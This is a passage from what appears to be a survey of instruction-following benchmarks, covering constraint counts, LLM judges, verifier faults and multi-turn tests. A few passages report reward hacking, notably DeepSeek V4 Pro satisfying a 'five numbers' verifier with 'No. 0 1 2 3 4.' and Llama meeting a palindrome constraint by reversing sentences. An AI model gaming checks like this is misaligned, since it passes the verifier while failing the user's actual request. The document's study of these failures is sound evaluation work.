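The average is misleading because it pools very different models. If one model meets each constraint 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, their average is 50%, which gives a pass rate of $0.5^8$, or 0.4%, on eight-constraint prompts. But the first model would pass 43% of those prompts and the second almost none, for an average of about 21.5%. Doing the calculation separately for each of Vasileva's 15 models and then averaging gives 1.5%. Most of that comes from GPT-5.5, whose calculated pass rate is 17%.

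Differences in difficulty between constraints can also raise joint success, but only if easy constraints tend to appear in the same prompts. Mixing easy and hard constraints within a prompt lowers it. If a model meets one constraint 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, it meets both 9% of the time, compared with 25% for two constraints that it meets 50% of the time each. The program that removes contradictions may group easy constraints together, though Vasileva doesn't report how much it does so.

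Clustered failures probably explain some of the remaining gap. Eight constraints form 28 pairs, so weak correlations add up. If every pair had a φ of 0.067, a standard model of correlated outcomes (the beta-binomial) would put joint success at about 0.5%, instead of the 0.075% expected under independence. Individual models also satisfy all their constraints more often than independence predicts. With five constraints, Claude Opus 4.7 met each one 80.2% of the time, which would imply full success on 33% of prompts, but it fully satisfied at least half. "Nearly independent" therefore describes pairs better than whole prompts. *ComplexIF* likewise finds that failures cluster in tasks that are hard for every model.

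### What else lowers the scores

Several features of Constraint Saturation Evaluation lower scores in ways that have little to do with following many constraints at once. One is the requirement to put answers in tags, because when a model omits them, the verifiers also check any stray text. Twelve models supplied the tags at least 90% of the time, but DeepSeek V4 Pro supplied them 73% of the time, Kimi K2.6 67% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 47%. These three models also have some of the steepest declines in the table, and the missing tags make those declines hard to interpret.

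The limit on output length mattered even more for some models. Most were limited to 4,096 tokens, which a model that reasons at length can use up before it answers. Claude Opus 4.7 was allowed 16,384, which moved it from tenth place to second. In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek fell below 50% at five constraints instead of three when it had a higher limit. The ranking therefore partly reflects each model's token limit.

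Refusals complicate the comparison further. They count as failures, and they make up about half of the failures by GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro on satisfiable prompts. But Vasileva excluded 340 prompts that a safety filter blocked for Claude Opus 4.7, because the model never saw them. That is reasonable for measuring the model's ability, but a user would get no answer whether the model refused or the filter blocked the prompt.

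Vasileva reports running every model at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model always choose the most likely next token, with one attempt per prompt. This can't be quite right for GPT-5.5, which rejects the temperature setting, as she notes elsewhere. Would other settings change the results much? In a side experiment with three other models, she allowed five varied attempts and counted a prompt as passed if any of them succeeded. If a model has probability *p* of passing on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it should pass at least once with probability

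$$1-(1-p)^5$$

The improvement was only about two-fifths of what this predicts, and the models could handle only one or two more constraints. They mostly failed the same prompts repeatedly, so random variation probably doesn't explain the collapse. Asking models to plan first made no consistent difference. A second pass to check the answer raised the task-level rate by 0 to 11.5 points.

The constraints are also artificial. Few people ask for sentences whose word counts form a palindrome, and Llama 3.1 405B often met that constraint by repeating sentences in reverse order. Of the responses that passed a requirement to include code blocks, 82% left some of the blocks empty. Vasileva acknowledges that real systems typically combine two to six constraints, and that her test leaves out tone and factual accuracy. The test's thresholds aren't necessarily limits on how many ordinary requests a model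 can handle.

One constraint can also break another's verifier. When a prompt required a numbered list, the program counting sentences could count the full stop after each number as the end of a sentence. An audit of an earlier version, with 30 types of constraint, disputed 10.2% of recorded failures. Such errors become more common as constraints accumulate, so they resemble the decline that the test is meant to measure. Vasileva later repaired several verifiers, but the repair she describes for separating lists from sentences does not include the ones that count sentences and paragraphs. Verifier errors may therefore account for part of the fall in paragraph structure from 100% to 40%.

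### Predicting success from the number of constraints

Harada and colleagues used more ordinary constraints, such as bullet points, keywords and minimum lengths, and independence fits their results better. They predicted a model's task-level pass rate by multiplying its pass rates on the individual constraints. At ten constraints, the average error was 34 percentage points when they used rates measured on each constraint alone, but 2 points when they used rates measured with the constraints given together.

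A rougher version of the calculation, which raises each model's average pass rate to the tenth power, shows the same contrast:

| Model | Met alone | Met among ten | Product of "alone" rates | Product of "among ten" rates | All ten met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high effort) | 100% | 98% | 100% | 82% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 60% | 48% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 92% | 60% | 43% | 38% |
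| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 54% | 20% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | 75% | 60% | 6% | 2% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B are indistinguishable when given one constraint, but when given ten, Claude satisfies them all 24 times as often. Qwen's success rate on each constraint drops by 20 points when it is combined with others, and the gap widens because the chance of meeting every constraint is roughly the product of the individual rates. These models are old, but the arithmetic still applies.

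The second product is a test of independence and not much of a forecast, because calculating it requires results at ten constraints. For forecasting, Harada and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to each model's results. If $P(n)$ is the task-level rate with *n* constraints, then

$$\log\frac{P(n)}{1-P(n)}=a+bn$$

The constants *a* and *b* differ between models. The formula doesn't account for which constraints are in the prompt, yet on new tasks its average error was 4 points at five constraints and 2 points at ten. It is less accurate beyond the range of the data used to fit it. Its error in predicting results for ten constraints was 3 points when the data went up to nine constraints, but 15 points when they stopped at five.

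The programming test shows that a single bad combination of rules can make the number of rules a poor predictor of success. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines within 79 characters 97% of the time when that was the only rule, but 2% of the time when it came with the five other rules. As a result, it satisfied all six rules on 1% of problems, while GPT-4o did so on 68%. One of the other rules required a copy of the MIT software licence, whose sentences run well past 79 characters unless the model adds line breaks. This may be why Claude 3.5 Sonnet exceeded the limit, in which case the two rules interfere with each other.

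There is no single number of instructions that a model can follow. To measure capacity with instructions of equal difficulty, Kutomanov (*Instruction Capacity*, 2026) had GPT-4o mini replace particular words in a meaningless text, with one rule per word. The model could follow about 37 rules with 95% of the replacements correct, or about half as many rules when every word needed replacing. In IFScale, another test that Kutomanov reviews, the best of 20 models included 68% of 500 required keywords in a business report. Vasileva compares her threshold of five or six constraints to the limits of human working memory, without claiming a shared mechanism. The resemblance is probably a coincidence, since a small, older model could follow dozens of replacement rules.

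These results measure compliance with individual constraints. Responses that satisfy every constraint become rare at much lower constraint counts. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested prompts with 10 to 160 rules, varying the rules' format and placement. According to Kutomanov's account, by 80 rules almost every response from all five models broke at least one rule, regardless of format or placement.

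### Constraints that apply to one section

People writing long documents often want different things in different places, such as a table in one section and plain prose in the next. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026), from AI21 Labs, introduces a benchmark for this called LIFT-Bench. Most of its 784 tasks give a topic and an outline, with constraints attached to particular sections. In a document about the ice hockey world championships, for example, the history section must be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times and explain how the event began. The benchmark checks these constraints only against that section.

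Other tasks, which the paper calls flat, have no outline, and every constraint applies to the whole document. Programs check features such as language, capital letters and keyword counts, while a judge model, Gemma 4 31B, checks content, tables, lists and code. In tasks with an outline, following the outline counts for 10% of the score and the other constraints for 90%. The scores are averages over constraints, so a document can score well without meeting all of them.

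| Model | Section-level tasks | Whole-document tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

Goldstein and colleagues compare nine models in their main results, which leave out GLM-5.2. Between section-level and whole-document tasks, GPT-5.5 drops from first to fifth, and Qwen3.8 rises from seventh to third. The exact ranks mean little, because third and fifth place are 0.02 apart and the margins of error are about 0.03. The drops in score are more informative. GPT-5.5 loses 0.25, compared with 0.11 for Kimi K3 and 0.13 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did poorly on Vasileva's test. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 have the same base model and the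 same section-level score, but GLM-5.3 scores 0.18 lower on whole documents, so the difference must come from later training.

Whole-document tasks have far fewer constraints than section-level ones, so the number of constraints can't explain their lower scores. When Goldstein and colleagues compared only tasks with ten constraints or fewer, whole-document tasks were still significantly harder for every model in the comparison except Qwen3.8. Of the two sets of whole-document tasks, the one with more constraints wasn't consistently harder either. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.74 on it and 0.71 on the other.

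Part of the explanation may be that a constraint on a whole document gives a model more places to break it. Another possible explanation is that the constraints conflict when they all apply to the same text. The program that generates the tasks avoids some conflicts but has no general check for them. For example, a document that must be entirely in capitals and also contain working Python code could be impossible to write.

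In section-level tasks, Goldstein and colleagues also added constraints elsewhere in the document while keeping a section's own constraints fixed. Each increase lowered that section's score by 0.4% for Kimi K3, 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 5.5% for GPT-5 nano. Strong models seem able to write one section without much interference from the instructions for others.

The judge probably inflates all of these scores somewhat. In a check against human annotators, it accepted 45 of the 78 responses they had rejected. Lenient verdicts can be especially misleading for long lists of constraints. When Harada and colleagues tried GPT-4o as a judge on ten-constraint prompts, it passed 65.7% of the responses, but only 21.3% met every constraint when checked by programs.

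Even an accurate average score can be much higher than the share of documents that meet every constraint. GPT-5.5 scored 0.91 on the longest and most heavily constrained documents. A model that met each of 30 constraints 91% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all 30 in only about 6% of documents.

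## Tone, content and other requirements that need a judge

Scoring a response to a request such as "write for a nervous first-time buyer, keep it warm, leave out prices" requires a rubric and a judge. Purpura and colleagues include similar conditions in their business-writing test, such as giving a reason or evidence for every significant claim and putting the most important point first.

### From a request to a score

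Suppose an estate agent asks a model for a short email explaining what a home survey is, with the three conditions above. The model writes:

> Hi Sam, congratulations on your offer! A surveyor will now look over the house and write a report on its condition. Nearly every report lists a few problems, so there's no need to worry when yours does. Most buyers pay a few hundred pounds for a survey and are glad they did.

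The judge receives the request, the email and one criterion at a time, and gives a reason before each verdict.

| Criterion | Judge's reason | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Does the email explain what a survey is? | It covers the visit and the report | 1 |
| Could someone new to buying homes follow it? | No technical terms | 1 |
| Does it reassure the reader? | It presents problems as normal | 1 |
| Is the tone warm? | Friendly greeting and congratulations | 1 |
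| Does it leave out prices? | "A few hundred pounds" is a price | 0 |

The email meets 80% of the criteria but fails under all-or-nothing scoring. A verifier that searched for digits or a pound sign would have missed the price. But another judge could reasonably consider "a few hundred pounds" too vague to be a price, in which case the email would meet all the criteria.

The person who writes the rubric also influences the score. Here, "nervous first-time buyer" became two criteria because an email can be easy to follow and still alarming. If the rubric's writer had split the first criterion into three and the email had met all three, the same email would have scored 6/7, or 86%.

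### From InFoBench to AdvancedIF

*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) breaks 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no questions. Its score, the "decomposed requirements following ratio", is the same as the constraint-level pass rate. Each question is graded strictly. For example, one instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, and a single two-sentence review is enough for a "no" on the one-sentence requirement.

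Three experts rated responses from 1 to 5 and then answered the yes-or-no questions about them. They agreed more on the questions than on the ratings, especially for complicated instructions. The questions can still be subjective. One asks whether a questionnaire would be "helpful" to hotel guests, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that people would struggle to agree on what that means. They found experts the most accurate graders but slow and expensive, so they used GPT-4 to score the full benchmark.

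*AdvancedIF*, from Meta, relies more heavily on experts, who wrote all 1,645 prompts and a rubric of up to 20 criteria for each. They kept only prompts on which a model had already failed, so the test is harder than ordinary use. OpenAI's o3-mini judges each criterion separately, and a response passes only if it meets them all. In one of the paper's examples, a response about hikes in the Ozarks would fail because its headings were bold but not also italic and underlined, even though it met the other six criteria.

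| Model | Reasoning | Complex single request | Carried through a conversation | System prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Full | 86.9% | 73.9% | 72.8% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5 | Minimal | 81.3% | 72.0% | 73.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Full | 83.4% | 73.3% | 67.3% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Minimal | 82.2% | 74.3% | 67.0% | 74.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Full | 78.5% | 67.1% | 59.5% | 68.4% |
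| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Minimal | 67.2% | 60.7% | 54.9% | 60.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Full | 75.9% | 61.8% | 53.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Minimal | 66.9% | 54.9% | 52.9% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 72.1% | 57.1% | 59.4% | 62.9% |

The paper concludes that less reasoning harms performance. The drop is clear for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which loses 7.5 points, but Gemini 3 Pro loses only 0.2.

Most models score lowest on system prompts, but those tasks also have the most criteria, averaging 9.8, against 7.4 for single requests and 6.1 for conversations. If GPT-5 met each criterion within a task type independently and equally often, its pass rates with full reasoning would imply that it met 98% of criteria in single requests, 97% in system prompts and 95% in conversations. The same calculation gives conversations the lowest rate in every row of the table. These estimates are rough because the number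 of criteria varies and failures cluster, but they suggest that individual instructions are hardest to follow when they must be carried through a conversation.

### Polished answers that ignore the instruction

All of these scores depend on the judge. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces LLMBar, a test of judges with 419 pairs of responses. Only one response in each pair follows the instruction.

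Zeng and colleagues tried to make the wrong response more attractive in 319 of the pairs. They mainly did this by finding a second instruction that resembled the original but asked for something different. A weak model answered the original instruction, and a stronger model or a person answered the second. The judge then had to choose between a plain response that did the task and a more polished one that did something else. The researchers kept the pairs that fooled ChatGPT-based judges at least half the time, then checked them by hand.

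With a simple prompt, GPT-4 chose correctly in 93.5% of the 100 ordinary pairs but only 73.1% of the adversarial ones. Its best score on the adversarial pairs was 82.8%, when it first wrote its own answer and a list of what a good answer needed. Two experts agreed on 95% of a sample of the adversarial pairs. Judges based on ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Falcon did about as well as guessing, or worse, although the selection process put ChatGPT at a particular disadvantage. Asking GPT-4 to reason before choosing lowered its score slightly, because its reasoning often favoured the more polished response.

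Models have since improved a lot on LLMBar, and *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is close to saturation. But choosing the better of two responses is a different task from deciding whether one response meets each item on a rubric.

### How accurate judges are now

Goldstein and colleagues report that the judge for LIFT-Bench, Gemma 4 31B, reached an F1 score of 0.73 against human annotators. This doesn't mean that it was right 73% of the time. Its 305 verdicts were:

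| | Judge accepted | Judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Humans accepted (227) | 221 | 6 |
| Humans rejected (78) | 45 | 33 |

The F1 score for a class combines how often the judge is right when it assigns that class with the share of true cases it finds.

$$F_1(\text{met})=\frac{2\times221}{2\times221+45+6}\approx0.90\qquad F_1(\text{not met})=\frac{2\times33}{2\times33+45+6}\approx0.56$$

The reported 0.73 is the average of the two F1 scores. The judge agreed with the humans on 83% of cases, but a judge that accepted everything would have agreed on 74%. Such a judge would have an average F1 of only 0.43, because it would never find a failure.

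Leniency like this makes models look more alike. Let *p* be the share of criteria a model really meets, *t* the share of met criteria that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of unmet criteria that it wrongly accepts. The measured rate is

$$tp+f(1-p)=f+(t-f)\,p$$

Here *t* is 221/227, or 0.97, and *f* is 45/78, or 0.58. A model that meets 80% of the criteria would score 89%, and one that meets 90% would score 93%, so a real ten-point gap shrinks to four points. These rates may differ on the full benchmark, because Goldstein and colleagues chose their sample to cover different types of constraint and both verdicts of an earlier judge.

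The amount of text the judge sees makes a large difference. When Goldstein and colleagues gave Gemma the full request and the whole document instead of the relevant part, it accepted 292 of the 305 cases and its F1 fell to 0.54.

Wen and colleagues found the same weakness in a larger study. They collected human verdicts on 6,011 responses to 842 instructions and tested 22 judges, including these four:

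| Judge | F1, constraint met | F1, constraint violated | Ranking correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.845 | 0.335 | 0.238 |

The responses met about three-quarters of the constraints, so a judge that accepted everything would score roughly 0.85 in the first column, which makes the second column much more informative. The last column shows how well each judge ranked several responses to the same instruction, where 1 means complete agreement with the human labels and 0 means no relationship. The human row comes from a separate group of annotators, whose F1 of 0.744 on violations suggests that some of the disagreement comes from debatable cases, which no judge could settle.

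To focus on harder cases, Pan and colleagues had four models judge each response and discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. They divided the rest into an easy set, where the four agreed on a second look, and a hard set, where two other models had to decide. The scores are balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on met and unmet criteria, so guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o, which many benchmarks use as a judge, scored 84.4% on the easy set and 56.0% on the hard set. On the hard set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7%, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.0%, and OpenAI's o3 scored highest with 84.8%. However, o3 was one of the two models that decided the hard cases, which probably helped it. People who checked 160 of the labels agreed with 85% of them, so small differences between the best judges mean little.

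Studies disagree on whether tone is especially hard to judge. Wen and colleagues found that judges fell furthest behind humans on style and on "situation" constraints, which require a sense of the social context. In Pan and colleagues' data, three of four judges did slightly better on tone than on criteria in general, though most did worse on whether a response stayed in an assigned role. The difference may be due to how Pan and colleagues chose their cases. They left out cases on which all four models agreed, including any where all four misjudged the tone in the same way.

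Judges are more accurate, and their scores are closer together, when they assess one criterion at a time and give reasons. GPT-4.1's accuracy was 82.2% with this method, compared with 63.4% when it judged the whole rubric at once without explanation. When judging the whole rubric at once, GPT-5.1 gave a set of responses from Qwen2.5-7B a score of 55%, while GPT-4o gave the same responses 80%. When judging one criterion at a time with reasons, three judges gave scores ranging from 62% to 74%.

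Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested five judges on datasets that included medical conversations. Clarifying the rubrics made the judges agree more with each other, but not more with people. Pan and colleagues' improvement is more convincing because accuracy rose too.

Judges can also be too strict. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) prompted its judge to give strict, conservative verdicts. In a manual audit, every response the judge had failed turned out to follow the instructions.

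### When verifiers are wrong

Verifiers are consistent, so a faulty one makes the same mistake every time. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) found several such faults in IFEval. One prompt requires the "#" character at least four times, but the verifier could count only the letters a to z. Another prompt asks the model to repeat a sentence that contains commas and to avoid commas, so no response can pass.

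Maintaining the verifiers can introduce new faults. When *ComplexIF* updated its verifiers to match the latest IFBench code, the reference answers to three tasks stopped passing. It kept those tasks and counted them as failures for every model, which lowers all scores slightly without favouring any model.

Many verifiers work well. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) compared 19 verifiers with human labels, and after one repair, 18 matched exactly. The other, which checked for at least two named sources, wrongly rejected three of 15 responses. But each comparison used only 15 to 31 labels, and a verifier that is wrong 10% of the time could still have about a one-in-five chance of matching every label in a set of 15.

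Tests for agents have more serious problems. *Veritas* (2026) ran solutions written to be right or wrong through the official checks of six benchmarks. In τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, the checks for 33 of 146 tasks rejected an agent that did nothing, but they accepted one that came close without succeeding. In 24 more, an agent that did nothing passed the comparison of database records. MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools, relies on a model as judge. On 72 of its 500 tasks the judge gave different verdicts on identical input, and on 47 it rejected a correct answer that was worded differently.

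A verifier can also work as designed and still reward an answer that ignores the request, as with the flower-shop problem. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from IFBench in which a response had to include exactly five numbers. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4." and got full marks. Three judges gave that response an average of 2 out of 10 for how well it answered the request. Without the constraint, the same model's answer scored 9.33.

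This example is part of a wider pattern. The leading models that Yoon and colleagues tested all answered the requests well without an added constraint. When a constraint was added, answer quality fell most in the models that scored highest on meeting constraints. This resembles the trade-off that Pyatkin and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-72B, and it matters more when developers use the same verifiers as training rewards.

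### Which comparisons survive a change of judge

If a judge makes errors at the same rate for every model, it can shrink the gaps between them without changing their order. In the formula above, the measured rate rises with the true rate as long as *t* is larger than *f*. The order can change if the judge is more lenient with some models than with others. Suppose model A meets 85% of the criteria and model B meets 80%, and the judge accepts 97% of the criteria each one meets. If it also accepts half of A's failures and 80% of B's, because B writes more smoothly, A scores 90% and B scores 94%.

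Judges are probably more lenient with some models than with others. LLMBar showed that polish can mislead a judge, and Zeng and colleagues cite earlier findings that judges favour long responses and responses from models similar to themselves. AdvancedIF used an OpenAI judge, and OpenAI's GPT-5 came first. The judge doesn't seem to favour everything from OpenAI, since GPT-4.1 came last among the models with full or no reasoning, but a smaller bias could still affect close results. Goldstein and colleagues reduced this risk by using a judge from Google and testing no Google models.

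A score of 75% from one judge can't be compared with 65% from another if the choice of judge can move one model's score by 25 points. Small gaps under a single judge are also unreliable, including GPT-5's lead of 3.2 points over Gemini 3 Pro on AdvancedIF. GPT-5's lead of 14.1 points over Claude 4 Sonnet would probably remain under a different judge, because it is large and appears in all three settings. The effect of reasoning on Gemini 2.5 Pro is also fairly reliable, since both sets of responses come from the same model and probably have a similar style.

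Comparisons between AdvancedIF's settings are less reliable because scoring is all-or-nothing, so a judge that wrongly rejects one criterion fails the whole task. If o3-mini wrongly rejected 2.6% of met criteria, as Gemma did in Goldstein and colleagues' sample, a flawless model would pass about 85% of the conversation tasks but only 77% of the system-prompt tasks. The judge's errors may therefore explain part of the apparent difficulty of system prompts.

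## Instructions that must hold through a conversation

All the constraints in a single prompt apply at once. In a conversation they arrive at different times, and the user can change or cancel them. Suppose someone is planning a trip with a chatbot:

| Message | The user writes | Rules for the reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Where should I stay in Lisbon? Answer in French, in under 100 words." | French, under 100 words |
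| 2 | "And where should I eat?" | French, under 100 words |
| 3 | "Any museums? You can use up to 150 words from now on." | French, up to 150 words |
| 4 | "Summarise the plan in English, just this once." | English, up to 150 words |
| 5 | "How do I get to the airport?" | French, up to 150 words |

The fifth message contains no constraint, but to answer it correctly, the model has to apply a rule from the first message and an amendment from the third, and stop applying an exception that has expired.

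Yang (2026), in *When Instructions Change*, distinguishes two errors in such conversations, breaking an instruction that is still in force and obeying one that no longer is. Most multi-turn tests check only for the first. The second is harder to detect. A 90-word reply to message 5 satisfies both the old limit and the new one, so it doesn't show which limit the model was following. Similarly, if a user lifts a ban on the word "very", a reply without the word doesn't show that the model is still obeying the ban. Yang leaves both kinds of case out of the score for obsolete instructions.

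### Multi-IF and MultiChallenge

Multi-IF (2024) extended IFEval's prompts to three turns in several languages. *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests with a small, fixed number of turns, like Multi-IF, saturate easily.

Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* covers four skills: keeping to instructions from the first message, using details the user mentioned earlier, editing earlier versions of a text, and staying consistent with earlier replies. A judge scores only the final reply, by answering one yes-or-no question that a person wrote for that conversation. In a conversation about desserts, for example, the question is whether any suggested recipe contains nuts. The judge doesn't need to read the conversation to answer. Judges agreed with experienced human raters 93% of the time when they used these questions, compared with 36% when they had to assess the raw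 conversation.

The best scores have risen quickly. In March 2026, Gupta and Siegel noted in *MultiChallenge Update* that the top three models were within 2.5 points of each other, and wondered whether 66% might be a soft ceiling. Scale Labs now lists GPT 6.1 Sol at 82.0%, Gemini 4 Argon at 78.7% and Muse Spark at 75.5%, with margins of error of four to five points. These scores combine all four skills, so they are a poor guide to how well models keep instructions. Gupta and Siegel found that models had improved most at keeping instructions and remembering details. Editing earlier versions was the hardest skill, with an average score of about 38.5%.

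### How ComplexIF works

*ComplexIF* generates its conversations automatically, in six steps:

1. A model takes a request from an existing benchmark and removes every requirement about the form of the answer, which leaves only a topic.
2. A program draws one to three constraints from 54 of IFBench's 58 types and fills in their numbers and keywords.
3. A model playing the user plans four to ten messages about the topic. They ask only for content, so they can't contradict the constraints.
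4. A model works the first constraint into the opening message and any others into later ones. If this changes a number or a quoted phrase, a program discards the task.
5. A strong model, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, plays the assistant. The simulated user adapts each message to the reply before it.
6. The strong model writes up to eight final replies, and the task survives only if at least one of them meets every constraint.

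The tested model then receives the whole conversation, including the strong model's replies, and writes only the last reply. In one task, the user asks for a poem in which an unquoted explanation follows every quoted phrase. Two messages later, the user adds that the last word of each sentence must be the first word of the next. In the final message, the user asks for a more timeless version without repeating either rule. Claude Opus 4.6 obeyed the first rule but ended one sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light", so it failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed both rules.

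This program-checked half of the benchmark has 1,245 tasks. The other half has 1,471 tasks modelled on AdvancedIF, with a median of six criteria each. Programs check about a fifth of those criteria and three judges check the rest. In one of these tasks, the system prompt sets early 2023 as the cutoff for the assistant's knowledge of social media trends and instructs it to admit this when asked about later ones. When the user asked what was popular in June 2024, Gemini 3.1 Pro confidently described the latest trends. It met the other five criteria but failed the task.

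### Results for 14 models

| Model | Program-checked tasks passed | Rubric tasks passed (average of three judges) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.4% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.2% | 70.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 28.8% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.5% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 22.2% | 63.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 18.2% | 60.1% |
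| Qwen3 32B | 11.9% | 55.4% |

The scores in the first column partly reflect whether a model reasoned before answering. Claude and Gemini did, while the Qwen and Gemma models did not. In a separate experiment, reasoning raised Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6%, which would have put it second. The two leading families, Claude and Gemini, are easier to compare because both used reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 17-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6 is consistent with Gemini's lead on IFBench, the source of the constraints.

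Average success on program-checked tasks fell from 33.4% with one constraint to 12.5% with three. With three constraints, the Claude and open-weight models succeeded 26% to 38% as often as they did with one, and the two Gemini models about half as often. The share of individual constraints met did not fall, so the drop came from having to meet several at once.

Claude Opus 4.6's first place on the rubric tasks is less secure. Opus wrote those tasks, their criteria and the earlier replies, and was one of the three judges. Opus leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 6.0 points when Opus is the judge, but by 3.2 with GPT-OSS 120B and 1.6 with GPT-5.5. The solvability filter also helps Opus under every judge, because it removed tasks that Opus couldn't solve in eight attempts but kept those that only other models would fail.

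Changing the judge moved each model's score by 5 to 9 points, though the three judges ranked the 14 models in almost the same order. Even a stable ranking can reflect tasks that favor one model.

*ComplexIF* found no sign that longer conversations were harder. The success rate rose by 0.53 points with each extra turn (standard error 0.46), so the 95% confidence interval for going from four turns to ten runs from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 9. Models also met constraints from the opening message as often as more recent ones. The paper concludes that, in conversations of this length, models have trouble satisfying accumulated requirements rather than remembering them.

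### Conversations that end when the model keeps failing

Conversations in EvolIF, a benchmark by Jia and colleagues, have no fixed length. A simulated user changes topics, returns to old ones, and adds, alters or removes constraints. The tested model writes every reply, and each one is scored. Programs check nine groups of constraints, and GPT-4.1 judges three more (emotion, style and suitability for an age group).

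The length depends on the user's "patience", which starts at three. Each reply that breaks any constraint reduces it by one, and a fully compliant reply restores it to three. The conversation ends when patience reaches zero, after three consecutive failures. Jia and colleagues tested ten models on 150 conversations, including these seven:

| Model | Average turns before the end | Turns expected if failures were independent | Success after a failure | Stability |
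|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 68 | 29.1% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.4 | 50 | 27.5% | 60.8% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 11.8 | 26 | 24.3% | 54.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 10.2 | 23 | 19.5% | 48.4% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 9.5 | 21 | 16.0% | 46.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.6 | 17 | 15.9% | 44.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 13 | 19.1% | 39.4% |

Stability is the share of replies in a conversation that meet every constraint, averaged over conversations. The third column is not in the paper. It follows from the share of all replies that failed, *q*. If each reply failed with that probability regardless of what came before, the average number of turns until three consecutive failures would be

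$$\frac{1-q^3}{(1-q)\,q^3}$$

EvolIF ends a conversation after three failed turns in a row. GPT-5 failed on 27% of turns, so its conversations would have lasted about 68 turns on average if failures were independent. They lasted 19, so the failures must have been concentrated in certain stretches or conversations. One likely reason is that a difficult constraint stays in force for several turns. Grok 4 Fast met only 9% of constraints that required a keyword an exact number of times, while GPT-5 met 91%. Three turns under such a constraint would usually end a conversation with Grok 4 Fast, so conversation length in EvolIF depends partly on a model's ability to count words.

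This also complicates the recovery scores in the fourth column. Jia and colleagues treat them as a measure of resilience after a mistake, but the simulated user's script doesn't depend on the model's replies, so nobody tells the model that it made one. A model may also fail to "recover" because the next message contains the same rule that it couldn't follow before. Because every conversation ends in three failures, the scoring lowers both recovery and stability. A 19-turn conversation can have at most 16 successful replies, or 84%.

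Jia and colleagues found that conversations ended most often around turns 4 to 5 and 11 to 12, which they interpret as a "shared complexity ceiling". The first cluster is partly a result of the test's design, because a conversation ends after three failures in a row and so can't end before its third turn. Even a model with a constant failure rate would eventually fail three times in a row, so these endings alone don't show that longer conversations are harder.

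### Fifty turns

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, tested the effect of conversation length more directly. They extracted constraints from real chats and kept those that suit most questions, that models rarely meet by chance, and that several judges usually score the same way. They generated 50 everyday questions for each of 200 invented people and attached the constraints in different ways. Each of eleven models wrote all its own replies, and GPT-OSS 120B judged every reply.

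| Constraints | Average fall in accuracy, turn 1 to turn 50 |
|---|---|
| One, given at the start | 26% |
| Three, given at the start | 38% |
| One at the start, then two more | 63% |
| Random mixture of additions and replacements | 27% |

The first two rows are the clearest evidence that models comply less as a conversation goes on, because their rules never change. The third row exaggerates the effect because replies must meet one constraint at the start and three at the end. The judge's errors add to the exaggeration. It accepted only 88% of answers written to obey a constraint, so it is more likely to wrongly fail a reply that has three constraints to meet.

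The decline also varied between models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the best of the eleven, lost at most 12% with one constraint at a time or a random mixture, but 25% with three constraints from the start and 40% when they were added one by one. Neither Canaverde and colleagues nor Jia and colleagues tested a Claude model.

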